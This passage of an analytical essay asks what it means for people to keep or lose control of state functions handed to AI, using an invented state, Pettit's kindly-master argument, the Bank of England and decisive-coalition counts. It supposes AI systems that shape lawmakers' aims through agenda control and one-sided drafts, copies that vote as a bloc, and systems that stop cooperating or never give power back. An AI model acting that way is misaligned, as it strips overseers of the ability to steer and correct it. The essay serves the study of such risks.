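The two conditions are weaker than they look because the human reasons a system must track may belong to its designers, its programmers or a legislature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has that weapon under meaningful human control. A benefits system that tracked only its supplier's reasons could therefore also be under meaningful human control, even if Parliament had no control over it.

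Whether people are in control also depends on which of their reasons the system tracks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes *proximal* reasons, which are close to the action, such as an intention to send this draft now, from *distal* ones, which are further from it. A system can track the proximal reasons perfectly and fail to track the distal ones. For example, if an official tells the benefits system to clear the backlog by Friday, it may do exactly that but fail to support people who can't work, which is the reason for having a benefits office.

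### The kindly master

It would be strange to say that a slave with a kind and attentive master is in control, yet their relationship could satisfy both conditions of meaningful human control. The master does whatever the slave would like, and he would act differently if the slave's wishes changed. He also understands what he is doing and accepts responsibility for it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit uses this case to argue that freedom requires more than getting what one wants. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, points out that the slave can act as he wishes only as long as the master wishes it too. He quotes the seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney: "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, restates the point in answer to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who challenges the role that Pettit's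 tradition gives this idea in deciding what states should do. The slave lacks control over his own life however that dispute about freedom and politics is resolved.

The American colonists had a similar complaint. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax they hated, and at the same time declared that it had full power to make laws binding them. The colonists got the result they wanted on the tax, but keeping it depended on a legislature that claimed the right to reverse it.

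Pettit (2012), in *Democratic control*, a chapter of his book *On the People's Terms*, says that to control a government, people need influence that pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. That influence must be *individualised* (each citizen has a share), *efficacious* (it works) and *unconditioned* (it doesn't depend on somebody else's goodwill). He thinks a public that is ready to resist secures the last condition. This suggests another reason why the departure of the caseworkers and engineers mattered, since they were among the people best placed to resist.

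People can strongly influence an outcome without getting what they want. In the earlier veto example, a woman whose ideal was 50 ended up with 90, because refusing would have left her with 10. If her ideal fell to 45, she would accept at most 80, so the outcome would fall by ten points when her ideal fell by five. Her influence would be very high if measured only by how strongly outcomes vary with her wishes, yet she would get 80 when she wanted 45. *Responsiveness*, the degree to which outcomes change when what people want changes, is evidence of control only if the outcomes move to where people want them.

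### If people changed their minds tomorrow

These arguments suggest a test with two questions. If people wanted something different tomorrow, would they get it? And would they still get it if the system, or whoever runs it, stopped complying? The table applies both questions to the slave and the invented state, using the staffing figures assumed earlier.

| Case | If people's wishes changed, would the outcome follow? | Would it still follow without the system's cooperation? |
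|---|---|---|
| Slave of a kindly master | Yes | No |
| Benefit claims, with 500 caseworkers on standby | Yes, once Parliament changes the rules | Yes, about a week after somebody notices |
| Grid, with 60 dispatchers left | Yes | Not for over four years, unless a rival's software is available |
| Air defence | Yes, if officers change the rules between attacks | Officers could switch it off but not do its work |
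| Budget, with a ministry draft as the fallback | Yes, for changes that members can specify | Only as far as the ministry's own draft allows |

The results view covers only how things are going now. The first question adds what would happen if people's aims changed, and the second adds what their power rests on, which is mostly the state's ability to take the function back. Practical reversibility therefore matters even to a Parliament that is entirely happy with its software, because without it Parliament would be getting what it wants only because the software happened to comply.

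In Pettit's account, a thing can dominate people only if it can recognise their choices and decide whether to interfere with them. A household robot that tidies the furniture each evening is an agent in his sense but can't dominate anyone. Software that balances power stations probably can't either, so "goodwill" may seem the wrong word for it. But people can lack control over something that isn't dominating them, such as the weather, and software can stop doing what they want without any ill will. The supplier may change it in an update or go bankrupt, or somebody else may obtain the credentials.

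Pettit briefly considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and is designed to do everything citizens might wish. He rejects this because no robot could keep up with changes in technology, culture and people's sense of their own interests. Even if one could, later generations would be subject to the will of those who installed it, unless they could question whether to keep it. The first objection looks weaker now than in 2019, since AI systems can take new instructions in ordinary language. The second still applies, and resembles Jefferson's complaint about old laws.

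The results view has a good reply. Pettit grants that his argument against virtuous rulers would fail if they could not lose their virtue, but he thinks this fantastical for human beings. It might be less fantastical for software. Suppose engineers could prove that a system would always do what Parliament told it, including switching itself off. Parliament would depend on it completely, but a person also depends completely on her right arm, which she can't replace, and nobody doubts that she controls it. The answer to the second question then wouldn't matter, because the system couldn't stop cooperating. This reply seems right, but it depends on the proof. Nobody can give one for a system that its supplier can change overnight, and a long record of obedience is a poor substitute, as the example of the kindly master shows.

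### The Bank of England

Britain's handover of interest-rate decisions does fairly well on both questions. Until 1997 the finance minister set the rate. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury tells the Bank at least once a year what counts as price stability, and a committee of nine at the Bank sets the rate to achieve it. The target has been 2% inflation since December 2003. If inflation misses it by more than one percentage point in either direction, the governor must write an open letter explaining why.

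If the government wanted 3% inflation, it could change the target in a letter, and the committee would have a legal duty to pursue the new figure. The government also has powers that don't depend on the committee's goodwill. The Chancellor appoints the committee's four outside members, and Parliament can amend the Act. The Act gives the Treasury a reserve power to direct the Bank on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, if the public interest requires it. The Treasury does this by an order, which lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. No government has used this power.

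Under the accounting standard on company control, the reserve power would probably count as protective. Ministers' ordinary power to set the target each year is much better evidence that they have control. Taking the function back would also be easy compared with the grid, because choosing a rate takes a meeting of a few informed people, and many economists outside the Bank could do it.

The record is less conclusive than the law. The move to a 2% target in 2003 came with a change of price index and required little change in interest rates, so it barely tested whether outcomes follow a new target. In October 2022 inflation reached 11.1%, far above the target. By the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, ministers had then lost some control over inflation, because they couldn't reliably reach their goal. But they hadn't lost control over the Bank, which was trying to do what they had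 told it to do. Judging whether a handover has led to a loss of control therefore requires specifying what people have lost control of, because the same figures can result from a system that disobeys or from difficult conditions.

### When setting the goal is too little

The Chancellor's part is a letter, and its most important content is a single number, the 2% inflation target. This gives the Chancellor substantial control over something that affects every mortgage in the country, because the number determines much of what the Bank should do. A goal is specific enough if people don't much mind which of the remaining options the system chooses. The grid's aim of cheap and reliable electricity passes this test, but a mandate to tax and spend as the system judges best fails it. The Bank is in between. Its committee has some choice over how quickly to bring inflation back to 2%, and a faster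 return can put people out of work, so the committee decides part of the aim as well as the means.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities".

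This sounds like the British arrangement, and with tasks of a few days the goals are probably detailed, because somebody has to define each task before the system starts. The priorities would determine much less of the work if the tasks took a year. "Make the next model better at reasoning" leaves open which ideas to try, which results to believe and when to give up, and those choices are a large part of research. The sentence about priorities could stay true even as the tasks grew that long. Britain also has an outside check on whether the Bank is meeting its goal, because official statisticians who don't work for the Bank publish the inflation figure. A laboratory that relies on its AI systems to run the experiments and summarise the findings has no such check on whether its priorities were followed, unless it creates one.

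Those summaries could also shape the next set of priorities. This is the hardest case for any test based on what people want, because their wishes may have adjusted to match the outcomes. If a budget system's drafts gradually persuade members to value home care less, each draft will give them what they want. A slave who has learned to want only what his master allows also gets what he wants.

Persuasion alone doesn't show that control has gone, since members of Parliament have always changed their minds after hearing from officials. Agenda control and one-sided summaries affect what members choose, but the question here is what they would choose if nothing stood in their way. An experiment could give a partial answer. Members would first write down what share of the care budget should go to home care. A random half would then read the system's draft, and the rest would read a draft by an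 independent office that favours home care. If the two groups afterwards wanted 44% and 46%, their aims would be mostly their own. If they wanted 38% and 52%, whoever writes the draft would be setting much of the goal.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports an argument from some philosophers that meaningful control requires a system to respond to the reasons people really have, not just to the considerations that happen to move them. This would avoid the problem, because a budget system that had talked members out of caring about home care would fail the test, however pleased they were. But somebody has to decide which reasons people really have. If the system decides, it could overrule every member of Parliament and still pass. If the members decide, they will judge by aims the system has already influenced.

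The experiment is also limited because it needs a second draft from a source the system hasn't influenced. In the tenth year of the invented state, several such sources would probably exist. By the fortieth, the independent office, the newspapers and the members' own advisers might all have formed their views by reading the system's work, and then the two drafts would differ very little. The members would agree with one another and with the budget, and nobody could find out what they would have wanted without the system's influence.

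## Combining the criteria and judging humanity as a whole

The twentieth year of the invented state is better than the fortieth for judging the four functions together, because members could probably still find an opinion on the budget that the budget system hadn't shaped. The system has been running for twelve years by then. The table uses the figures assumed earlier.

| Function | Can people take it back? | Can they refuse? | Do they understand it? | Does it follow what they want? |
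|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims | Yes, about a week after somebody notices a problem | Fewer than 5% of decisions | Poorly, since officials think the queue is clerical | It follows new rules, but 3,000 people a year get wrong refusals |
| Electricity grid | Not by hand for over four years | Not single plans, only the overall aim | Well enough, since failures show at once | Yes |
| Air defence | Officers could switch it off but not do its work | Only beforehand, by choosing where and how it operates | Poorly, since there may be no attack for decades | Probably, but nobody can be sure before an attack |
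| Budget | Partly, because the ministry can still write a poor draft | Yes, but the fallback is so bad that members accept a great deal | Poorly | Up to the limit that the fallback sets |

No function does well on every criterion, and none does badly on every criterion, so the verdict depends on how the criteria combine.

### Which criteria control needs

A criterion is *necessary* if nobody has control without meeting it, and *sufficient* if everyone who meets it has control. The earlier cases include a counterexample to nearly every claim that a criterion is necessary or sufficient.

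| Criterion | People in control without meeting it | People who meet it but lack control |
|---|---|---|
| Practical reversibility | Telephone users, whose calls nobody could now connect by hand | A Parliament with caseworkers on standby that doesn't know claims are going wrong |
| Real veto | A Chancellor who sets the Bank of England's target but has no vote on interest rates | A president who wants more spending than Congress offers and can only block bills |
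| Understanding | Members who rely on an honest auditor's red light | A retired dispatcher |
| Responsiveness | None so far | The slave of a kindly master |

Responsiveness is the only one that looks necessary, and it isn't sufficient.

Under a *disjunctive* definition, people lose control as soon as they fail any one criterion, so humans would have lost control of the telephone network when the last hand-cranked exchange closed. A *conjunctive* definition requires them to fail all four, so the slave would still be in control, because he gets what he wants and may understand his master very well.

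Adding up scores doesn't help either. Telephone users can hang up or change companies, and their calls go where they want, but they couldn't run the network by hand and few of them know how it works, so they meet two of the four criteria. The slave also meets two, responsiveness and understanding. Any scheme that weights the criteria equally will therefore give the slave and the telephone users the same score.

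The scores mislead because the criteria play different roles. Responsiveness is close to control itself. Taking a function back, refusing its output and understanding it are ways to make outcomes follow people's wishes and to keep them following. People may not need all three, but they need enough of them to achieve this.

### A candidate definition

A group of people controls a function to the extent that it meets three conditions.

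1. It can steer the function. If the group came to want a different outcome that was feasible, the function would move to that outcome before the delay became intolerable, counting the time needed to notice a problem.
2. Its steering is secure. The group could still steer if the system that does the work, or whoever runs that system, stopped cooperating.
3. Its aims are its own. The group can form and revise its aims using information that the system hasn't shaped.

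The group has *lost* control if it used to meet these conditions substantially better and now fails any of them for the decisions within the function that matter most to the group.

The definition is graded because each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree. But a high score on one condition doesn't make up for failing another, which is why the slave lacks control under this definition. The definition does not include authorisation.

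In the twentieth year, the benefits system fails on steering, because nobody notices the wrong refusals until long after claimants have started to lose their homes. The grid passes on steering but fails on security. Installing a rival's software would take longer than the country could last without power, so the grid would pass only if the rival system were already in place and ready to take over. The budget also fails on security, because members cannot get better terms than the ministry's poor draft allows. It may be starting to fail on aims as well.

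What a state loses by automating its air defence depends on what its crews could do before. They could identify and engage a single aircraft by hand, and the state can no longer do that. No crew could have stopped a salvo of missiles without software, so the state hasn't lost that ability, but it now depends on the system for both tasks.

The definition also gives sensible results outside the invented state. Telephone users meet the security criterion because there are several companies. The Bank of England passes because ministers and Parliament could overrule it, and a system that provably always obeyed would pass too.

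### Governments and their armies

The hardest case for this definition is an ordinary army. If a country's soldiers all stopped obeying, the government couldn't make them obey, and it couldn't train a replacement in time. So no government seems to have ever met the security condition for its army, police or tax collectors. A definition that implies nobody has ever controlled an army is of little use for judging the handover of one to software.

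Something close to this happened in Germany in March 1920, when a naval brigade marched into Berlin and installed a right-wing politician, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. Most of the army's leaders refused to fight the brigade, and the elected government fled the city. But the unions called a general strike, senior civil servants wouldn't carry out Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. He gave up after four days.

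The government had lost its army and still recovered, because the people it depended on didn't all stop cooperating at once. An army is also made up of many people, so some units may mutiny while others stay loyal, and a general planning a coup has to worry that his officers will report him. The condition should therefore be that a group could still steer if any *one* system, or any set of people or systems likely to act as one, stopped cooperating.

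With this change, most governments count as controlling their armies fairly well, and governments in countries with frequent coups count as controlling them badly, which seems right. The change also explains why replacing 5,000 caseworkers with one system matters, even if the system is more obedient than the average caseworker. A fault, an update or a stolen password can change all of the system's decisions at once. Somebody in Kapp's position who held the credentials for the state's payment, power and weapons systems would have needed clerks much less.

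The repair requires someone to judge which agents would act as one. Copies of a single model probably would, and models from different companies might.

### From one function to a whole state

A state that has lost control of four functions hasn't necessarily lost control of its affairs, because Parliament may still decide on schools, courts and foreign policy. The number of lost functions is a poor measure of the extent of the loss, since some functions affect whether people can recover the others.

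The budget is one of these. The AI system drafts the budget, which would have to include the money to keep extra dispatchers on the payroll. If the system judged the dispatchers poor value and left them out, members might never learn that anyone had proposed them. The grid would become harder to take back, although nobody had made a decision about it. Losing the budget and the grid is therefore worse than losing two unrelated functions.

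Whether the state can take back control also depends on other states. Suppose that 190 countries have each kept 60 dispatchers and need 400 to run their grids by hand. One country in trouble could borrow the missing 340 from the rest, about 3% of their combined total. If a fault in a shared model hit every country at once, the world's 11,400 dispatchers would be enough for only 28 countries. So each country, looking only at its own case, could truthfully report that it was able to take back control, even though humanity as a whole was not.

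### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux offer a way to measure control at the level of groups, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn many people's preferences into one decision. A *coalition* is any set of members, and it is *decisive* if the group always chooses what the coalition's members agree on, whatever everyone else wants. If a decisive coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator, as *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) notes in the related setting of merging a group's conflicting beliefs. A *minimal* decisive coalition is one that would stop being decisive if any member left.

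The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Moon and Boudreaux think these measures apply to many kinds of decision-making and can reveal when a loss of human influence starts to accelerate.

A five-member committee that decides by majority shows how the measures behave. Any three members are decisive and no two are, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. Suppose the committee gives some of its seats to copies of one AI system, which always vote together. The last column assumes each human is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others.

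| Seats held by the AI | Minimal decisive coalitions | Of these, with only humans | Fewest humans in any of them | How often the AI's side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 3 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 69% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With two seats, the AI system needs only one of the three humans to vote with it to win. With three seats, it wins every vote. The remaining two humans can attend, speak and vote, but their votes can't change the outcome.

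The number of coalitions stays at ten when the AI system gets its first seat, so that number alone doesn't reveal the change. Judging only by the composition of the coalitions, someone might accept two AI seats, because every minimal coalition still contains a human. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. Requiring one human in each decisive coalition would allow two AI seats and an 88% success rate.

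The result also depends on the copies voting together. If three independent AI systems held the three seats, there would again be ten minimal coalitions, and nine of them would include a human. The committee's rules give every seat one vote in both cases, so de jure there is no difference between a committee with three copies of one system and a committee with three separate systems.

### Three ways to lose influence

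Moon and Boudreaux identify three mechanisms by which AI reduces human agency, and each would affect the committee differently.

Under *human disenfranchisement*, fewer humans take part. If two members leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three are decisive. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, but all are still entirely human.

Under *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain their own decision-making power, as in the table. The benefits system in the invented state is the fullest example, because it decides claims itself.

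The loss from *AI agenda control* is harder to count. If five humans vote by majority on a list that an AI system has drawn up, there are still ten minimal decisive coalitions of three humans each. One way to show the loss is to count coalitions for every feasible plan, not just the listed ones. If the system leaves plan D off the list and members can't add it, even all five together can't choose it, so the committee has no decisive coalition for that plan.

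Majority voting may even make agenda control easier. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for ranking three or more options must have a dictator if it always ranks them consistently, respects unanimous preferences and compares any two options only by how people rank those two. Majority voting has no dictator, but its rankings can go in circles, as they did with plans A, B and C. So a group with many small decisive coalitions looks healthy on Moon and Boudreaux's measures, but whoever schedules its votes can choose the winner.

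### The end state

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux, in his interview with RAND, gives several reasons why people might be unable to leave this state. The AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing systems from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. The first reason applies only if the coalition consists of AI systems.

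A definition of lost human control needs more than the existence of a single minimal decisive coalition. A committee that can act only when all five members agree has exactly one such coalition, which contains everybody, and nobody has taken away the members' say. A single human dictator also fits the description. To tell these cases apart, people need to know how large the coalition is and who belongs to it.

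Gafni (2025) gives a reason to worry about dictatorship in particular. The paper studies voting rules that people can use to vote on their own replacement, and it calls a rule *self-maintaining* if no other rule could replace it in such a vote. When each voter's preferences are like independent tosses of a fair coin and ties may be broken in any way, only a dictatorship is self-maintaining. A dictator always gets his way, so he can't gain from another rule. This doesn't show that committees drift into dictatorship, because voters would need a reason to choose one, and other assumptions about voters may give other results. But speed or expertise could be such a reason, and these are the usual reasons for handing functions to AI systems.

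Moon and Boudreaux's measures could also overstate a loss. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats a deployed AI system as a voting rule, which turns many people's preferences into one decision, and proposes to judge such systems by the standards theorists apply to voting rules. Suppose the three AI seats on the committee always voted for whatever a weekly poll of the public favoured. There would be a single minimal coalition with no human in it, yet the public would decide every question. The seats would only pass on the poll's result, and the people who answered it would have gained influence at the expense of the committee's human members.

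Whether that arrangement leaves the public in control depends on the security condition. If the AI system could stop following the poll and nobody could replace it in time, the public would be in the slave's position.

### Whose control

The system holding the three seats might instead follow instructions from the company that built it. The committee's human members would then have lost control, but some humans would have gained it. "Human control" can therefore mean control by *some* human, by a particular public, or by people in general.

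The philosopher Adam Bales separates three kinds of disempowerment in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. *Domination* is illegitimate power over someone. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to build a good life, including getting food and shelter and forming relationships. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales applies this last term to the species as a whole, so a single human dictator's whims would count as human influence. On this usage, a company that ran every government on earth through its software would have dominated nearly everyone without disenfranchising humanity.

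Bales mentions in a footnote that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from people losing democratic control of it. If a definition depended only on whether some human is in charge, both cases would count as a loss of human control, but the company taking over from an elected parliament would not.

*Human empowerment in an AI society*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a much broader definition that counts people imposing their wills on others as disempowerment, along with the loss of humanity's ability to steer. This covers the company, but it puts bullying and the end of human influence in the same category. Specifying which group lost or gained control of which function avoids both problems. For example, parliament may have lost control of the budget while the supplier's owners gained it, and these two claims can be checked separately.

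*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that when a few models make decisions that millions of people used to make, power may either go to a small group or move away from humans entirely. These may be hard to tell apart in practice, but officials could check whether the owners can get a different result when they want one. If even the company can't predict or change how its system treats claims, nobody has the control that Parliament gave up.

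Bales's categories only partly fit the invented state, because he is writing about AI systems that seize power. People there mostly live well, so few are incapacitated, although a man who loses his rent payments because he sees doctors too rarely might be. Humanity as a whole is not disenfranchised, since this is one country.

Domination is less clear, because it requires the power to be illegitimate, and Parliament approved these systems. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who, with the team's consent, decides how it trains and who plays where without disempowering anybody. Parliament also consented, but Bales suggests that legitimacy plausibly depends partly on whether the powerful could ignore people's interests or act against them. A team can sack its coach, but if Parliament couldn't do without its supplier, its original consent would justify the supplier's power less than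 the team's consent justifies the coach's.

Bales also distinguishes the case in which AI systems influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people prefer. He says this isn't disenfranchisement but raises similar issues. Under the candidate definition, it counts as a loss of control because people would fail the condition about having their own aims.

### Getting richer while losing influence

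Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people's influence shrinks while their living standards hold up or improve, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet basic needs. The absolute kind overlaps with what Bales calls incapacitation.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and 60 of them go to people as wages. After AI systems take over most work, it produces 2,000, and people receive 5% of that, or 100 units, through welfare payments and small shareholdings. They are two-thirds richer, but the share of all spending that ordinary people direct has fallen from 60% to 5%, so builders, farms and power stations would mostly fill orders from somebody else.

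Under the definition, whether that is a loss of control depends on the function. People with 100 units can still steer the food supply if they can spend enough on food to give farms a reason to supply them. They may no longer be able to steer how land is used if the owners of data centres can outbid them for it. Their position would also be less secure than income figures show, because welfare payments stop if whoever pays them decides to stop. Wages can stop too, but an employer who needs workers has a reason to go on paying.

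Relative disempowerment is the kind that sanctioned handovers are more likely to produce without anyone objecting. Voters who get poorer usually notice.

### Whether humans ever had control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports an objection from a 2021 work by Lee that humans can't lose control because they never had it. The objection has a good deal of truth. Nobody controls the world economy, and states fight wars that most of their citizens didn't want. If "humanity" means all people deciding together, no such body has ever existed to hold control or hand it over.

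But people have had influence, and it can shrink. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit points out that states need citizens to pay taxes and to fight. He compares future states that run mainly on AI with today's oil states, which he says tend to be authoritarian because they don't depend on most of their citizens for revenue.

The evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and in 2011 reported no such effect, which suggests that some of the difference existed before the oil wealth. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. The comparison therefore supports the modest claim that needing people gives governments one reason to listen to them, and that governments may have other reasons that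 remain when the need is gone.

Even that modest claim answers the objection. Kapp's coup failed because clerks and tram drivers stopped working. They controlled neither the state nor the market, and none of them could have chosen the next chancellor. But they could stop Kapp, which they couldn't have done if software had been doing their jobs.

Humanity has also sometimes come close to deciding something together. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the agreement, and countries have since phased out nearly all production of those chemicals. For that one function, people noticed a problem, settled on an aim and got roughly what they wanted. If nobody could do this again because the relevant industries answered only to AI systems, people would have lost an ability they had used.

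The objection still holds for functions that nobody has ever steered. People can't lose control of the world economy as a whole, for example. They could lose the chance of ever gaining it, but a word such as "foreclosed" would describe that better.

### Whether the term needs a sharp threshold

Critics may also say that "loss of control" is a useless term if nobody can say exactly when it happens. A term with a vague boundary can still apply to clear cases, as "heap" does to a large pile of sand. But the complaint is partly practical, because if control is lost gradually, those responsible can always claim that the threshold is still some way off.

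Some cases have a sharp line. In the committee, it comes with the third seat, and in the example of the experienced staff who leave after each handover, it comes with the third handover. The complaint applies to what lies between such lines, where people can still make comparisons. A grid that would take two years to recover is under firmer control than one that would take four, whether or not control of either counts as lost.

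When people have to act on a vague term, an authority can set a threshold. The drink-drive limit in England is 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, while Scotland lowered its limit to 50 in 2014. Both limits are useful because drivers know them before they set off, although neither marks the point at which a person becomes drunk. The difference between them hasn't made the word "drunk" meaningless.

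A parliament could do the same with handovers. Before the first one, it could decide that no function may go to a system unless it passes the recovery test applied to the grid, and that no single model may run more than two essential functions. The figures would be partly arbitrary. Members could later vote to relax them, but they would have to do it openly, and somebody would probably ask why.
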